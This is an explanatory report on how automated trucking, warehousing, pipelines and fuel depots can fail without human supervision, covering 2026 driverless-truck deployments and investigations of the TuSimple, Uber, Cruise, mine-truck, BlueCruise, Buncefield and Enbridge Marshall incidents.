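# Failure modes of automated road freight, logistics and fuel distribution without human supervision

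## What runs without a driver or operator, and the terms needed

Automated freight and fuel distribution is the movement of goods and fuels by machines that no driver or operator controls from moment to moment. It includes self-driving heavy trucks on public highways, warehouses where software directs cranes and mobile robots, container ports with automatic cranes, and pipelines and fuel depots that a few people monitor from a distant control room.

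Fuel pipelines have run under remote control for decades using conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as stopping a pump when the pressure passes a limit. Driverless trucks have hauled paid freight for only about two years. They depend on learned models, which are software that engineers fit to large amounts of recorded data instead of writing the rules themselves. Engineers can't tell what a learned model will do by reading it, as they can with a written rule, so its developers have to test it, and tests cover only a sample of the situations a truck can meet on the road.

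### From refinery to filling station

Refineries make diesel using a control system that holds temperatures, pressures and flows near the values that engineers set. The system works by feedback, in which a sensor measures a flow, a controller compares the reading with the target, and a valve opens or closes slightly. Many refineries also use software with a mathematical model of the plant to adjust many targets together. Separate safety equipment shuts a unit down when a reading passes a limit, and operators handle start-ups and upsets.

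The diesel then enters a pipeline as one batch among several, often with petrol or jet fuel ahead of it and behind it. Schedulers fix the order of the batches in advance. Controllers run the line through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software for monitoring and controlling pipelines and similar plant from a distance. A pump station may have nobody on site. The controller, perhaps hundreds of miles away, sends a command to start a pump or open a valve, and a small industrial computer at the station carries it out. In a few cases the computer also acts without a command, most importantly to stop a pump when the pressure gets too high. Leak-detection software compares what enters the pipe with what leaves it and raises an alarm if the two don't match, but the controller commonly decides whether to shut the line.

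The pipeline ends at a tank terminal, a depot where companies store fuel and load it into trucks, ships, barges or railcars. Gauges measure the level in each tank, and an alarm sounds or a valve closes when the fuel reaches a set height. At the loading rack, terminal software reads the driver's card, checks the order, meters the fuel into the truck and blends in additives at a fixed proportion. It blocks the flow until the truck is earthed and has a working overfill sensor. The truck driver often does the physical work of loading without a terminal employee present.

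Dispatch software takes tank readings from filling stations, forecasts when each tank will run low and plans the truck's deliveries. The forecasts may come from simple statistics or from a learned model, and forecasting is the step on this route most likely to use a learned model. The driver brings the fuel to the station, connects the hoses and makes sure each product goes into the right underground tank. A pump controller releases fuel once the payment system approves a card, and some stations sell it with no staff present.

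Conventional automation or a person therefore makes almost every decision on this path. When something goes wrong, the cause is usually a sensor, a rule, a network or a control-room procedure, and rarely a learned model.

### From order system to shop

A grocery retailer's ordering software forecasts what each shop will sell, often with a learned model, subtracts the stock recorded on the shelf and orders the difference. A warehouse management system then chooses where to store each pallet, which order to fill first and which worker or machine should fetch the goods. Below it, control software moves conveyors and cranes by fixed logic, and traffic software gives each mobile robot a route so that two of them do not enter the same stretch of floor. Learned models in the warehouse are used mainly for vision. For example, a robot arm that picks mixed items needs one to locate an object and choose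 a grip. Goods from overseas first pass through a port, where similar planning software assigns containers to cranes and stacks.

Transport software picks a carrier and a departure time, and a truck takes the pallet to the shop or to another depot, where an employee unloads and scans it. The scan updates the stock record. The next order is based on that record, so a false entry causes a wrong order.

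### The truck

On the road, learned models make decisions that can kill someone within seconds. The Kodiak AI system, one of the two this section follows most closely, combines cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. MicroVision (2026), which supplies the lidar, claims reliable detection beyond 250 metres. At 65 miles an hour, a truck covers that distance in about eight and a half seconds. Within that time, learned models must identify vehicles, people and obstacles from the sensor readings and predict how each will move. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and conventional controllers steer and brake. Developers differ in how much of the planning they leave to learned models. Some ordinary parts of a driver's job are not yet automated. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads*, citing the Wall Street Journal, noted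 that the trucks running between Dallas and Houston cannot sound their horns by themselves.

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the person drives with assistance, and at Level 3 the person may look away but must be ready to take over. A Level 4 automated driving system does all the driving within stated conditions, including its own fallback, so no human needs to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system would not be limited to stated conditions, but no one has built one. The Texas Legislature defined an automated motor vehicle as one whose system can operate at Level 4 or Level 5.

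The stated conditions, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the developers designed the system. Aurora Innovation, the largest American operator of driverless highway trucks by its own mileage figures, widened its domain over four software releases, which Jacobs describes in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. The first covered only daytime runs between Dallas and Houston. Later ones added night driving, then El Paso, and then a 1,000-mile route from Fort Worth to Phoenix that takes about 15 hours.

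"Fallback" means what happens when the system fails or reaches the edge of its domain. It should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the system brings the vehicle to when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Texas made the ability to reach that state after a system failure a condition of commercial authorisation, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). The risk is minimal compared with driving on, but a loaded truck stopped beside fast traffic still presents some risk.

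After a fault, a fail-safe system enters a state meant to be safe, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system keeps working, at least long enough to reach a safe place. Stopping the pump is generally a sound response to a fault at a pump station, but a truck at highway speed needs brakes, steering and some view of the road to stop well. The engineering firm Roush therefore installs redundant, or spare, systems in Aurora's newer trucks (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*).

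### Three meanings of "without supervision"

Companies and reporters use "driverless" and "unsupervised" for arrangements that differ a good deal in who could step in.

Some driverless trucks carry an observer who does not drive. After Aurora began commercial runs in 2025, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put a person in the driver's seat. Aurora told Lockridge's magazine that the request had no safety or technical reason behind it, and that the observer only monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns. Jacobs calls the same arrangement a requirement that manufacturers imposed, and Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) uses the term "partner-requested observer". An observer looks the same to other motorists as a safety driver, but a safety driver's job is to watch the road and correct the system.

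People at a distance can help some vehicles that have nobody aboard. In remote assistance, the vehicle still drives itself, and staff give it advice or confirmation, for example that it may pass a lane closure. In remote driving, a person at a distance steers and brakes. Remote driving needs a fast, unbroken connection to be safe, while advice can arrive a few seconds late without much harm.

In the strictest sense, "without human supervision" means that nobody is aboard or on site and nobody can be called on for help. This can happen without the operator choosing it, as when a truck with an empty cab loses its data connection or an unstaffed pump station loses its SCADA link.

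The term "human in the loop" overlaps with all of these. It means that a person must approve an action, or can step in, before it takes effect. A pipeline controller who decides whether to shut a line after a leak alarm is in the loop. Aurora's observer sits in the driver's seat but, according to the company, is not in the loop.

### Deployment at the end of 2026

Nearly all the figures that follow come from the companies themselves, and no outside body has audited them in the accounts cited.

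Aurora started regular driverless freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. It reported more than 250,000 driverless miles early in 2026, nearly 440,000 by the end of June and more than 500,000 in a post on 8 October. These totals are rounded, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable monthly rate. In July it began running a new series of International trucks with no one behind the wheel. On some trips with no one behind the wheel, a member of Aurora's roadside-assistance staff rides in the rear seat. Lockridge quotes the company as insisting that this person neither drives nor supervises.

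The size of Aurora's fleet is less certain, partly because some counts include every truck with the system installed and others only those that run without an observer. Early in the year Jacobs counted 30 trucks, of which 10 ran fully driverless. In October Financial Express, again relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the fleet was due to grow from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of the year, but did not say how many of the 30 were driverless. On 28 October the company said it had built more than 20 further driverless trucks that were about to join the fleet, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*.

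The target of 200 trucks looks hard to meet. Aurora expected to reach 20 trucks a week in early December. Four weeks at that pace would add about 80 to the earlier 30 and the 20 or so in waiting, for a total of roughly 130. The remaining 70 would have had to be built in November, when the line was still below its planned rate, and finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reported that supply delays and quality checks on components had slowed assembly. Without a count of the trucks, 200 is still only a plan, and the company's figure of 30,000 by 2030 is even less certain. In October, a federal exemption removed one obstacle by letting driverless trucks use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on a shoulder.

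Kodiak instead began away from the main highways. Its customers own the trucks, which carry sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. The company said that 35 of them were running with no human in the cab at the end of June, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (Mogg, 2026) also gives 35 as the number of customer-owned trucks, but says that only some Kodiak trucks carry freight with nobody behind the wheel, so the number running without a human is less certain than the number of trucks. MicroVision put the customer-owned fleet at 37 on 3 November.

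Kodiak's highway service has hauled freight between Dallas and Houston since April 2026 with what Mogg calls a safety observer in the cab. Kodiak planned to remove the observer on the 219-mile corridor by the end of the year, but first had to finish its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. By Kodiak's own measure, the safety case was 93 per cent complete at the end of August. On 16 November MicroVision still described the launch as upcoming. Up to that date, then, Kodiak's highway trucks ran with a person aboard, and its driverless work was the sand hauling.

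Other firms are at earlier stages or disclose less. Mogg lists Bot Auto among the companies testing and deploying trucks on major Texas highways, and FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Volvo and its partners launched a Texas service in the autumn. Waabi, a Canadian developer, announced on 2 December that its trucks were carrying cement from Dallas to a data-centre site in West Texas. The headline described the trucks as "autonomous", but Waabi does not expect to run without a driver until 2027. *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026), a Russian report on the project, noted that the published material did not disclose the number of trucks or whether a safety driver was in the cab.

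The law also varies by state. Since May 2026, Texas has required companies to hold state authorisation before carrying goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. California lifted its ban on testing automated vehicles above 10,000 pounds on 28 April and issued its first permits, to Aurora and Kodiak, in August. The trucks must have a safety driver behind the wheel and may not test on roads posted at 25 miles an hour or less except on a direct route between destinations (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The Teamsters union has asked a court to repeal the rules. Kodiak has hauled produce the 255 miles from Fresno to Los Angeles since 22 September (FleetOwner, *Kodiak and DTL Transport partner to deploy 75 autonomous trucks*). These runs count as supervised driving because the California permit requires a safety driver.

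None of the cargoes named in these accounts is fuel. Kodiak's trucks carry sand to oil wells, and the other loads are cement, produce and general freight for customers such as FedEx and Werner. The accounts cover only a handful of firms in one country, so they do not rule out a driverless tanker elsewhere. One reason to expect tankers to be automated late is that their drivers also earth the vehicle, connect the hoses, check the product and watch for spills, while an automated driving system replaces only the driving. Freight and fuel distribution still depend on each other, since most freight trucks burn diesel and most filling stations receive their fuel by truck.

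### Seven failure modes

The modes below can overlap, and a single incident may pass through several of them.

1. Wrong action: the system does something unsafe while its equipment works as built.
2. Action on stale data: the system responds correctly to information that is no longer true.
3. Unsafe stop: the system halts as designed, but where or when halting creates a new danger.
4. Common-cause fleet failure: one fault or event disables several vehicles, sites or safeguards at once.
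5. Overload of remote staff: more machines need help at the same time than the people on duty can give.
6. Loss of manual fallback: the automation is unavailable and the ability to carry on the work by hand has gone.
7. Spread to dependent systems, or cascading failure: a failure causes further failures in systems that depend on the first.

Common-cause and cascading failures need different defences. Spare vehicles or sites help against a common cause only if they do not share that cause, which is hard to arrange when a whole fleet runs the same software. Stocks, slack in the schedule and a way to disconnect one system from the next help against a cascade.

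## Accident investigations of automated trucks and cars

Automated vehicles record what their sensors detected and which commands their software issued, so investigators can often reconstruct a crash to within a fraction of a second. How much of that record reaches the public depends on who investigates. A federal board published the log of Uber's fatal 2018 crash. Cruise hired consultants to analyse its 2023 crash and released their work with many passages blacked out. The most important detail about the 2022 crash of a TuSimple truck comes from an internal company document that a newspaper saw.

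### An old steering command: TuSimple, 2022

On 6 April 2022 TuSimple, a San Diego developer, was testing a self-driving truck on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer in the cab. The truck suddenly turned left across a lane and struck a concrete barrier. According to the company's filing, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022), the safety driver took over the steering, and the crash scuffed a tyre and broke a radar unit. Nobody was injured.

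The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022) explains the turn, based on the internal document. Someone in the cab had engaged the automated system without rebooting it properly. The software then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that it should have erased. A truck travels about 2.7 miles in that time at 65 miles an hour, so the command was probably meant for a different stretch of road.

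Some of the sequence remains unclear. According to Contreras in *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*, the company said the self-driving functions had been off for about 30 seconds before the crash. If that is right, the command was already about two minutes old when the system disengaged, and the published accounts do not explain why the software still held it. TuSimple also told regulators that the system was "not functional" when the crew tried to engage it, yet it could still turn the steering wheel.

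TuSimple called the event a failed attempt to engage the system "as a result of human error". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that this was misleading, because the automated system had turned the wheel. They said the software should not engage until it is working properly, should reject any command more than a couple of hundredths of a second old, and should never steer that sharply at 65 miles an hour. Each safeguard would have interrupted the sequence at a different point, so by the researchers' account the crash could happen only because all three were missing. They are conventional software checks that do not depend on a learned model.

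TuSimple's own fix supports the researchers' view. After grounding its fleet, the company changed the software so that a person cannot engage it unless the computer is fully functional. If such a check could have prevented the mistake, its absence was part of the cause. TuSimple later acknowledged that both its computer system and the safety driver were responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*.

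The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, closed its inquiry without a penalty. TuSimple said the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had declined to open its own inquiry. The lack of a penalty doesn't confirm the "human error" account, which the company had revised.

Four months before the crash, TuSimple had sent a truck 80 miles through Arizona with nobody in the cab. An empty cab on Interstate 10 would have had nobody to engage the system too early, but also nobody to steer the truck back. According to the Journal, safety drivers had already complained that turning the wheel did not always switch the system off. TuSimple replied that it reviews its employees' concerns.

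### Changing labels and delayed braking: Uber, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo with one operator aboard, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. TuSimple's software had acted on an old command, but Uber's car had fresh sensor data for more than five seconds before the impact and still failed to brake. The table condenses the log of the car's data printed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

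| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
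| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert, gradual slowing begins |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not use the woman's steady progress across the road to predict her path. Instead it gave each class of object a typical goal. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for an object it had continually classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

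With 1.2 seconds left, a rule from Uber's engineers delayed the response further. They defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, roughly 0.7 g, or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from causing violent, needless manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

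During that second the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber had designed the software to brake hard after the delay only if that could still prevent a collision, not to soften the impact. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's system was driving. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

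The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019).

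By law, the NTSB does not assign fault. Its ranking of causes reflects how Uber ran the test, expecting its unfinished software to make mistakes and relying on a person to catch them. In a vehicle with nobody aboard, there would have been no human check on the discarded positions and the suppressed braking.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as the system allowed even when a collision was unavoidable. Uber told the NTSB that the revised version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The company made this estimate itself, for a crash whose details it already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different crash.

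### A harmful pull-over: Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of them struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon who had also criticised TuSimple's testing, combined the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Smith (2024) noted that the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents put the company in the best possible light. Findings against Cruise are therefore more credible than those that excuse it.

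The Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light while a pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. When she was in the robotaxi's lane, a learned model predicted that she would leave it before the robotaxi arrived, and the robotaxi kept accelerating. She cleared that lane but stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Cruise's software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian.

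The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software stopped tracking her consistently, and she fell into its lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment would have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent the command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles an hour.

Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Both findings can be true, because a computer can react faster than a person. How the car is judged then depends on whether the standard is a human driver or what the machine could have done. Koopman objects that the analysis switches between the two.

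The events after the impact are less disputed. The car stopped 1.78 seconds later. Its collision-detection software wrongly recorded a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject that spot as a place to stop. The car moved off again 0.05 seconds after stopping and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

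The car stopped only because the woman's body was holding back a rear wheel, and the software registered the difference in wheel rotation as a vehicle fault. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Without the wheel fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving, and Cruise had not designed it to wait for their advice. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander.

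The pull-over was a fallback manoeuvre, meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Exponent found no failed hardware or software, so here too the equipment worked as built but took the wrong action. Koopman proposes waiting briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. He suspects that public anger over robotaxis blocking traffic had led Cruise to favour moving its cars quickly. Waiting would be harder for a truck stopped in a live highway lane.

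California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

### Haul trucks at Western Australian mines

Iron-ore companies in Western Australia run very large driverless trucks on private mine roads. Control-room staff assign the routes, and many of the other vehicles on those roads have drivers. In two incidents there, people nearby misunderstood what the trucks were going to do.

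WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between an automated truck and a water cart with a driver. A controller directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection was in the control system but not marked on the ground. The water cart was coming the other way. It had a display for following the truck's path, but its driver did not know that the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart in its path but, at about 40 kilometres an hour, could not stop in time. The cart driver suffered minor injuries. WorkSafe criticised how the mine planned and assigned roads in its control system.

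WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss involving two driverless trucks. The trucks correctly stopped after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. They were still connected, but other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the control system kept a protective zone around each of those vehicles. Staff assumed that the two trucks had also lost their connection and could not restart by themselves, so two operators went to board them.

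Staff had instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one that had lost contact, its protective zone disappeared. With nothing left to stop them, the two trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. Neither had detected a person about to board. One operator climbed into a cab and took control, while the other got out of the way.

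As in the TuSimple crash, a machine resumed an earlier command at a dangerous moment. The haul trucks' command was still valid, however, and people were mistaken about what state the trucks were in. WorkSafe Western Australia noted that the operators did not look at the lights on the trucks that showed their operating mode. It also suggested that earlier communication faults may have made the operators less alert to danger. A truck waiting for a temporary hold to clear looks much the same as a disabled one, and the same confusion could endanger a mechanic or police officer who walks up to a driverless truck on a highway shoulder.

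Two collisions in 2019 drew more press attention, but the accounts cited here rely largely on the mining companies' statements. Burton (2019) reported in *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* that one of Fortescue's trucks ran into a parked one on 11 February. Fortescue's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. Fully Loaded, an Australian trade outlet, quoted the state's mining regulator as saying it was still discussing the findings with the company.

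Two driverless trucks, travelling at 27 and 14 kilometres an hour, collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine at about 11 p.m. on 16 March. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar* attributed the crash to road conditions, not the control system. According to Mining Technology, BHP said that heavy rain had made the road slick and that one truck had slid into the other. The state's code of practice had only a general line about suspending work in bad weather.

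Road conditions alone do not explain the accidents, because driving includes choosing a speed that suits a wet surface, and setting an operational design domain includes deciding when the rain is too heavy to operate. Either the trucks were going too fast for the conditions or someone should have suspended operations.

### Drivers who relied on the system: Ford BlueCruise, 2024

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways, though they must keep watching the road. Two fatal crashes involving the system in 2024 are relevant to automated trucks that still carry a safety driver.

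In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a car stopped in the centre lane and killed its driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford entered a 45-mile-an-hour work zone at about 72 and hit two stationary cars, killing both drivers. In each case, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved clear moments earlier. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reported that in both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor its system braked or steered before impact.

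The NTSB judged that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary vehicle when travelling at highway speed at night, which left the driver as the only defence. It found that the San Antonio driver had relied too heavily on the automation while distracted by the car's screen. It gave the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash as alcohol impairment and distraction, likely from a phone, and tied the distraction to overreliance on the system.

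Ford had installed a camera to detect inattention, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. The camera also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Skores reported in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is consistent with the NTSB's criticism of the system's design.

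The San Antonio crash is better evidence on overreliance than the Philadelphia crash, because alcohol alone might explain much of the latter. Neither driver was a trained employee, so the findings may overstate the risk with professional safety drivers. But Uber's operator, who was paid to watch the road, also looked away. Unlike these crashes, controlled experiments can isolate the effect of automation on attention.

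### Mechanism and frequency

Investigations are good at establishing how a failure happened. With a detailed log, investigators can trace the failure step by step and work out which change would have stopped it. The finding can apply well beyond the original vehicle, since any system that stores commands could act on an old one. None of the cases above involves a truck with an empty cab on a public highway, so they show which faults to test for in Aurora's trucks but not whether those trucks have them.

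Accident investigations cannot show how often a fault occurs. TuSimple's crews may have engaged a half-started system many times before April 2022, and probably nobody would have noticed if the stored command had been to continue straight ahead. Investigators also see a skewed sample, because deaths and leaked videos prompt inquiries and harmless errors usually don't.

Official crash counts provide only some of the missing information. The Verge's *TuSimple reportedly tried to pass off a self-driving truck crash* (2022) cited NHTSA figures showing three trucks among 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and May 2022. Comparing the crash risk of trucks with that of the other vehicles would also require the miles each group drove. The NTSB found that federal crash data for Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise are "likely not comprehensive", partly because manufacturers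 may not learn of a crash promptly and differ in what they report.

TuSimple said that the Tucson incident was the first on the road for which it was responsible in 7.2 million miles of testing, and that its record was many times better than that of ordinary trucks. One incident is too few to support that comparison, and a safety driver was present to prevent crashes for nearly all of those miles.

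## Accident investigations of automated pipelines and fuel depots

Pipelines and fuel depots have a much longer accident record than driverless trucks, and government investigators have examined several of the worst cases in detail. All the plants described below had operators on duty and used conventional automation with no learned models, so any conclusions about AI control drawn from these cases are inferences.

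### A stuck gauge and a disabled switch: Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol from a pipeline began to flow into Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank could hold 6 million litres. At 5:37 the next morning petrol began to spill from vents in its roof, and over the next 24 minutes more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. The fire burned for five days.

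Britain's safety and environmental regulators investigated the Buncefield explosion jointly as the "Competent Authority" for major hazards. Their report, *Buncefield*, explains why each safeguard failed to stop the rising petrol from causing an explosion.

The first barrier was a gauge that measured the level in the tank and displayed it in the control room. At 3:05 a.m. the displayed level stopped rising, although petrol was still flowing in. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why it stuck. Staff did not enter the failures in the electronic defect log, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

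Three alarms, set at successively higher levels, should have sounded next, but all three depended on the stuck gauge, whose reading stayed below their trigger points. The supervisors normally relied on these alarms to control filling, so when none sounded, they had no prompt to check the tank.

A supervisor who did check would have had trouble spotting the fault. The control room's one screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack, behind four others. Operators elsewhere controlled the pipeline, and the depot's staff could not see its flow rate. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. If they had been able to see the flow rate, they could have worked out that the tank's level had to be rising.

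Software could have made the same comparison. The Competent Authority noted that later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, which implies that the depot's version could not. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported instead that the depot already had a similar function but apparently had not set it up correctly for Tank 912.

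The last automatic barrier was a separate high-level switch, mounted above the alarm levels. If the tank's floating lid rose far enough to lift a weight, the switch would sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Staff tested the switch by raising a lever, which activated the alarm circuit without petrol at that height. They then had to return the lever to horizontal, because a lower position disabled the switch. The lower position was useful only on tanks where the switch guarded against a low level.

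The switch needed a padlock to hold its lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made this clear to Motherwell, whose staff seem to have thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and installed the switch without it. A periodic test could therefore confirm that the alarm circuit worked and then leave the switch disabled.

The supervisors' screen also had a red emergency "stop" button, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors did not know that. To stop the pipeline, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site. The walls around the tanks, built to contain spills, leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through them. Fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater.

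Neither the gauge nor the switch gave any sign that it had failed. A stuck gauge displays a believable number, and when a tank is half empty, a disabled switch is silent, just as a working one would be. The two devices worked on different principles, but Motherwell had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers had failed to follow up faults in either. The devices were therefore not fully independent, and a calculation that assumed they were would have understated the risk. One supervisor had noticed the gauge becoming unreliable and asked for a backup switch. HSE's *Buncefield response* puts the fines and costs for the five convicted companies at almost £10 million.

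### Alarms explained away: Marshall, 2010

Unlike the controllers at Buncefield, who received no alarm, the controllers of Enbridge's crude-oil pipeline through Marshall, Michigan, received many. For more than 17 hours they attributed the alarms to something other than a leak. Enbridge ran the line from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) found that cracks and corrosion had broken the pipe. The controllers' decisions greatly increased the spill.

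| Eastern time, 25–26 July | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures in the final minute of a planned shutdown, and three alarms appear almost at once | The operator attributes them to the shutdown |
| By 6:03 p.m. | Leak-detection software raises a severe alarm | An analyst blames a vapour gap in the line, and the alarm clears because the flow has stopped |
| 9:25 p.m. | A resident calls 911 about a strong smell of gas or oil | Firefighters look for a gas leak, and nobody calls Enbridge |
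| 4:04 a.m. | Enbridge restarts the line, and leak alarms begin within eight minutes | Staff keep pumping for about an hour |
| 7:20 a.m. | Enbridge restarts the line again, and more leak alarms follow | Staff keep pumping for about half an hour |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead asks whether to send someone to walk the line | A regional manager sees no need and accepts another restart |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas-utility worker reports oil in a creek | Staff close valves on either side of the rupture within minutes |

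An estimated 843,444 gallons spilled. Enbridge pumped 683,436 gallons of that, or 81 per cent, into the broken pipe during the two restarts. By the time the NTSB published its report, the clean-up had cost more than $767 million, and about 320 people had reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

Enbridge's staff attributed the leak alarms to "column separation", in which the pressure falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. Operators close the gap by pumping in more oil. The leak-detection software compared measured flows and pressures with a mathematical model of the line, and the staff knew that the model became unreliable when there was a gap. But a large leak can also cause a gap, because it empties part of the pipe, and it produces the same indications.

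Column separation was a poor guess for this stretch of pipe because it usually occurs near high points, and the ground around Marshall is fairly flat. Enbridge's records for the line listed only three alarms from column separation in the previous year or so, none of them near Marshall. The guess was still reasonable from experience, since one analyst told investigators that column separation accounted for three of every five calls he received on a typical shift.

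The volumes also pointed to a leak. During the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour the receiving terminal in Sarnia, Ontario, had taken in only 71,062 gallons. The operator told a colleague at the terminal that the line either had drained during the shutdown or was leaking. After the second restart attempt, he said, "Something about this feels wrong." The terminal operator told investigators that he had also raised the possibility of a leak, and that the analyst had dismissed it.

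Each person in Enbridge's control room relied on someone else's judgement. The analyst called the alarms false, the on-call supervisor accepted this, and the shift lead acted on the supervisor's approval. But the analyst later told investigators that the operator was responsible for deciding from the pressures whether there was a leak. Enbridge had authorised operators to stop the flow, but it had never trained operators, analysts and supervisors together, and its training simulators did not reproduce the leak-detection alarms.

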